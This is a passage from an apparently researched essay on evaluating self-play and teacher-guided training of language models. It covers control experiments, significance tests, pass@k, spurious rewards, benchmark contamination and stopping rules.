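| The student takes on the teacher's traits | Answers to unrelated questions, compared with a control student | Before round 1, after the first round of imitation and after the last round |

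## Judging whether the student improved itself

Even if a student shows no sign of drift, its higher score may come from copying the teacher, from luck, or from having seen the benchmark in pretraining. Researchers can test for each of these, but even the more careful studies leave out some of the tests.

### Three controls

Suppose a teacher-guided loop raises a student's score by four points. To find out where the points came from, the team can train three more students from the same starting checkpoint:

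1. One uses self-play without the teacher. If it gains as much, the teacher added nothing.
2. One learns from the teacher's solutions without self-play. If it gains as much, copying is enough to explain the result.
3. One gets the same amount of the teacher's time without the loop. The teacher works on existing problems, and the student trains on the results. If this student gains as much, the team didn't need to generate new problems.

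Liang and colleagues ran the first two controls for SWE-growth. SWE-growth beat both on SWE-bench Pro, but only narrowly beat distillation, which used far more tasks. The loop therefore seems to use its teacher much more efficiently, though distillation on a few tasks might have worked almost as well as distillation on many.

The third control would settle this. The teacher could use the 110 repair attempts it made in the loop on the 101 original issues instead, about one attempt each. At its benchmark success rate of 38.5%, it would produce about 42 correct repairs. The student would fine-tune on those and then practise on the same issues with GRPO, so the control would lack only the planted bugs.

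Liang and colleagues also compare SWE-growth with SWE-MeM, a method that doesn't use self-play. They trained the same base model on 8,728 example solutions, then with reinforcement learning on 2,194 tasks. It scored 31.1%, only 0.6 points below SWE-growth. Training on a large collection of existing tasks can apparently improve this student about as much as the loop did, so the loop's main advantage is that it started from only 101 issues.

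When the loop has no separate teacher, other controls matter more. Bailey and colleagues count a theorem as proved if any attempt during the whole run succeeds, so the count rises even if the student learns nothing. A student that proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts on average has an 80% chance of proving it within 1,600 attempts, which is eight in each of 200 rounds. They therefore compared self-play with repeated sampling from the untrained model and with reinforcement learning on the same theorems. Self-play beat both, but the student was tested on the theorems it trained on, so the result doesn't show how much better it would do on new ones.

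They also looked at the last 300 theorems the student proved. As the student came closer to proving a theorem, it trained more often on practice problems written for that theorem. We would expect this if the practice helped, but a student improving for any reason will also solve more practice problems. The earlier comparison with a proposer that never saw the unsolved theorems is better evidence.

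In Tool-R0, Acikgoz and colleagues tested whether the proposer needed to learn. With a frozen proposer, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model raised its average score on five tool-use benchmarks from 24.9 to 41.7. The full method, which also trains the proposer, reached 47.8, so the frozen proposer gave almost three quarters of the full gain. The researchers also trained the same model on four existing datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples, and the best of these students reached 46.1. The five scores behind Tool-R0's 47.8 average 47.3, so its lead over that student is about 1.2 points instead of 1.8.

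| | SWE-growth | Self-Guided Self-Play | Tool-R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Code repair | Proofs in Lean | Calls to software tools |
| Grader | Test suites | Proof checker | Program that compares the call with the proposer's |
| Teacher | Separate frozen model | Frozen copy of the student, which scores problems | None |
| Rounds | 2, after a warm-up | 200 | 3 |
| Self-play without the teacher | Yes | Yes | The method itself |
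| Distillation without self-play | Yes, with far more tasks | No | No, but training on existing datasets |
| Same teacher budget without the loop | No | No | Not applicable |
| Other main control | Self-play plus the teacher's repairs | Reinforcement learning on the same theorems | Frozen proposer |
| Gain | 4.0 points on SWE-bench Pro | Fitted ceiling 7% above reinforcement learning | 23.0 points as reported |

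The gains in the last row aren't comparable, because they use different measures and the students started from very different levels.

### Gains, losses and luck

A small rise in the average score can hide many gains and losses on individual tasks. Liang and colleagues tested the initial student and a student trained for one round without the Kimi K3 warm-up on 721 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The trained student solved 65 tasks that the initial student had failed, and failed 44 that the initial student had solved.

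The other 612 tasks had the same result both times, so they say nothing about which student is better. If training had made no difference, each of the 109 changes would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √109, or about 10.4. The observed difference is therefore

z = (65 − 44)/√109 ≈ 2.0

standard deviations from zero. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The usual continuity correction, which allows for the fact that counts are whole numbers, reduces z to 1.9 and raises the probability to about 5.5%. So the evidence for an improvement is borderline, and falls on either side of the conventional 5% threshold depending on the correction.

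The counts may also overstate the improvement. A net gain of 21 tasks is 2.9 points, but the same version gained only 1.7 points on average over three evaluation seeds. The protocol allows one attempt per task for each seed, and Liang and colleagues don't say whether the 65 and 44 come from a single seed.

The student also may not have learned to solve 65 new tasks. If a model solves a task half the time, two tests of that task will give different results half the time, so 218 such tasks would produce about 109 changes without any training. Individual results are also hard to interpret. On one task in the paper, from the Open Library repository, the initial student and the teacher each succeeded in two of three attempts, while the trained student failed all three. In one attempt, it wrote the function that the repair needed but never called it. The student may have forgotten something, but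 a model that still solved the task two thirds of the time would fail three times in a row about 4% of the time, so a few such results among hundreds of tasks are unsurprising.

The significance test for SWE-growth's lead over self-play with the teacher's repairs is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares only three pairs of scores, one for each seed. With three pairs, a lead of 1.8 points is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test only if the differences have a standard deviation below about 0.7. The two methods' scores have standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.4, so if they varied independently, the differences would typically have a standard deviation of about 1.8. To reach significance, the scores must have risen and fallen almost together from seed to seed, which could be a coincidence, since the two students were trained separately.

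### Tasks that neither model had solved

Liang and colleagues report that the trained student solved 20 tasks that neither the teacher nor the initial student solved, out of 688 that all three completed. With the weaker teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, there were 25 such tasks. Copying the teacher can't directly explain success on tasks the teacher failed, so they take these results as a sign that the student can grow beyond the set of tasks its teacher can solve.

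Luck could explain them, though. As a purely hypothetical example, imagine that the benchmark contains 250 hard tasks, and that all three models succeed on each of them 10% of the time. With one attempt per model, the expected number that only the trained student solves is

250 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 20.

In this example the student has learned nothing about these tasks and has no advantage over the teacher. Pooling the three seeds, so that a task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, would still produce about 36 apparent discoveries from the same 250 tasks. We don't know how many tasks like this SWE-bench Pro contains for these models, but the example shows that 20 is not a surprising number.

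A quick check is to compare the 20 tasks that only the trained student solved with the number that only the initial student solved. If training changed nothing, the two counts should be similar. A better check is to run the teacher and the initial student again on the 20 tasks, about 30 times each. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt would fail all 30 attempts only 4% of the time. The trained student also needs 30 new attempts per task, because the team selected these tasks for its one success on each, and some of those successes were probably lucky. The three models would make about 1,800 attempts in total, fewer than three passes through the benchmark.

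### New ability or better odds

Repeated sampling can also help to show whether training gave the student a new ability or made it more reliable at something it could already do. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with solve rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

At k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. At k = 256, it is close to 1 for any problem the model solves in more than about 2% of attempts, so the benchmark average is roughly the fraction of problems the model can solve at least occasionally.

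Training can make the student more reliable on some problems and unable to solve others, so pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls, as in the earlier example of sharpening.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small k, where k is the number of attempts allowed per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them at large k. On the Minerva science and mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. On one competition, a base model also solved almost every problem that its trained version solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly sharpens what the base model can already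 do.

With hundreds of attempts, a model can guess the right number without valid reasoning. In a manual check of the hardest school mathematics problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results were similar in programming, where guesses rarely pass a full set of tests.

By contrast, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k. So a rise in pass@256 after teacher-guided self-play may only mean that the student copied new methods from the teacher. To show that the student went beyond the teacher, researchers also need the teacher's pass@256, and should look for problems that the student now solves but the teacher almost never does.

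Several later papers dispute how much a fall in pass@k proves. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a student can become able to solve new problems by getting familiar steps right more often. If a problem takes 20 steps and the student gets each right 60% of the time, it solves the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is about 1%. At 90% per step, it succeeds in 12% of attempts and its pass@256 is nearly 100%, which for most purposes is a new ability, even though the student has learned no new kind of step.

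Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the average hides real gains. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model and tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, while a larger number of others became unsolvable. Luck could account for part of this too. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and then a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256.

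The experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues is more convincing. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO gets no learning signal from these problems because every attempt receives the same reward. Chen, Zheng and colleagues instead used a raw reward of −1 for each failure, so the update made the failed answers less likely and other answers more likely. Their full method, which concentrates on such problems, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On two larger benchmarks, it only matched the base model or beat it by 0.2 points. The method therefore seems better at preventing losses than at adding new abilities.

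*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems where right answers are possible but rare. With limited attempts, training can settle on a wrong approach before the student produces a right one. A teacher could help most on these problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find problems near the limit of the student's ability, gives teacher guidance on those, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This is encouraging for teacher-guided loops, but the teacher introduced the new reasoning, so the wider coverage could come from imitation, as it did in Yue and colleagues' distilled model.

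Coverage doesn't always shrink without a teacher. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model through 13 checkpoints on school mathematics. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage, measured by pass@256, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They interpret this as sharpening, because the model could already solve nearly all the problems at the start. That is a fair reading of most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy, but the rise in pass@256 doesn't fit the claim that reinforcement learning always narrows what a model can solve.

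I think the evidence supports a weaker version of Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and often makes it lose some rare ones, but neither result is inevitable. A self-play study should report pass@k at several values of k for the initial student, the trained student and the teacher.

### When random rewards work

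Even a large gain over the base model can be weak evidence that a student improved itself if almost any training would have produced it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

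One explanation is contamination, meaning that the Qwen model saw the test problems in pretraining. Random rewards may then have helped it recall memorised answers. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) introduced an uncontaminated benchmark and found that only correct rewards gave consistent gains on it.

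*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo. On LiveMathBench, a test without these signs, training with spurious rewards still gave a small gain. Much the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so the model may simply have learned to format its answers as expected. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also found that format affects scores. The base model scored higher on every benchmark when they accepted a right answer in any of its boxed results.

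A competing explanation is clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Random rewards raise an answer's probability as often as they lower it, but clipping can stop these changes from cancelling exactly. The leftover change may favour whatever the model already tends to do, such as reasoning in code, which happens to help Qwen models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly suggests that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. It also notes that researchers had found contamination in the Qwen mathematics models only on validation sets such as MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. Whichever explanation is right, a gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the reward taught the model anything.

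Many of the best-known self-play results come from Qwen models and include MATH-500 or similar tests. An untrained Qwen model is therefore too weak a baseline, though the results may still be correct. Absolute Zero's much smaller gain with Llama is a reason for caution. In Tool-R0, by contrast, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models both gained about 4.5 points, which makes an explanation specific to Qwen less likely.

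The most direct control is to run the same loop with the same problems but assign the solver's rewards at random. If the student improves almost as much, the original rewards didn't cause the improvement. Researchers should also repeat the loop with another model family and test the student on problems published after both models' training data ended.

Self-play adds a contamination risk, because the proposer may also have memorised the benchmark. It can then write close copies of test problems into the training pool, even if the researchers keep the benchmark out of the training loop. Acikgoz and colleagues report that Tool-R0's self-written problems resembled the test benchmarks more closely than any of the human-curated datasets did. They see this as a sign of broad coverage, and it may be, but a proposer that had memorised the benchmarks would also produce similar problems. A team should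 therefore search the generated problems for near-copies of test questions.

### When to stop

The student's success on its training problems is a poor guide to when to end the loop. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' experiment, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1% after the fifth pass through the data, while accuracy on separate problems stayed at about 72%. Over the same period, average pass@256 on two harder benchmarks fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

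If the team uses the final benchmark to decide when to stop, it will tend to choose a checkpoint that scored well partly by luck. Among ten equally good checkpoints, the best score will be about 1.5 standard errors above the average. Liang and colleagues avoided this by stopping their longer runs when scores levelled off on a separate development set.

A team could make that rule more precise:

1. Before round 1, set aside a development set and a final test, both from sources that the loop never uses.
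2. After every round, measure pass@1 and pass@k on the development set, with the same k and the same number of attempts each time.
3. Stop when two rounds in a row fail to raise pass@1 by more than one standard error above its previous best, or when pass@k falls by more than two standard errors.
4. Return to the checkpoint with the best pass@1 from before any such fall in pass@k, and run the final test once on that checkpoint and on the controls.

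The development set has to be large enough to detect the expected gains. In SWE-growth's comparison, the two students got different results on about 15% of tasks. At that rate, one attempt on each of 500 tasks gives a standard error of about 1.7 points on the difference between two checkpoints, which is as large as SWE-growth's gain in one round. Eight attempts per task would reduce the error to about 0.6 points if most of the changes are due to chance. That is 4,000 attempts per round, which for code repair could cost more than the training. A team that can't afford this could test every second or third round instead, so that the expected gain between tests is larger.
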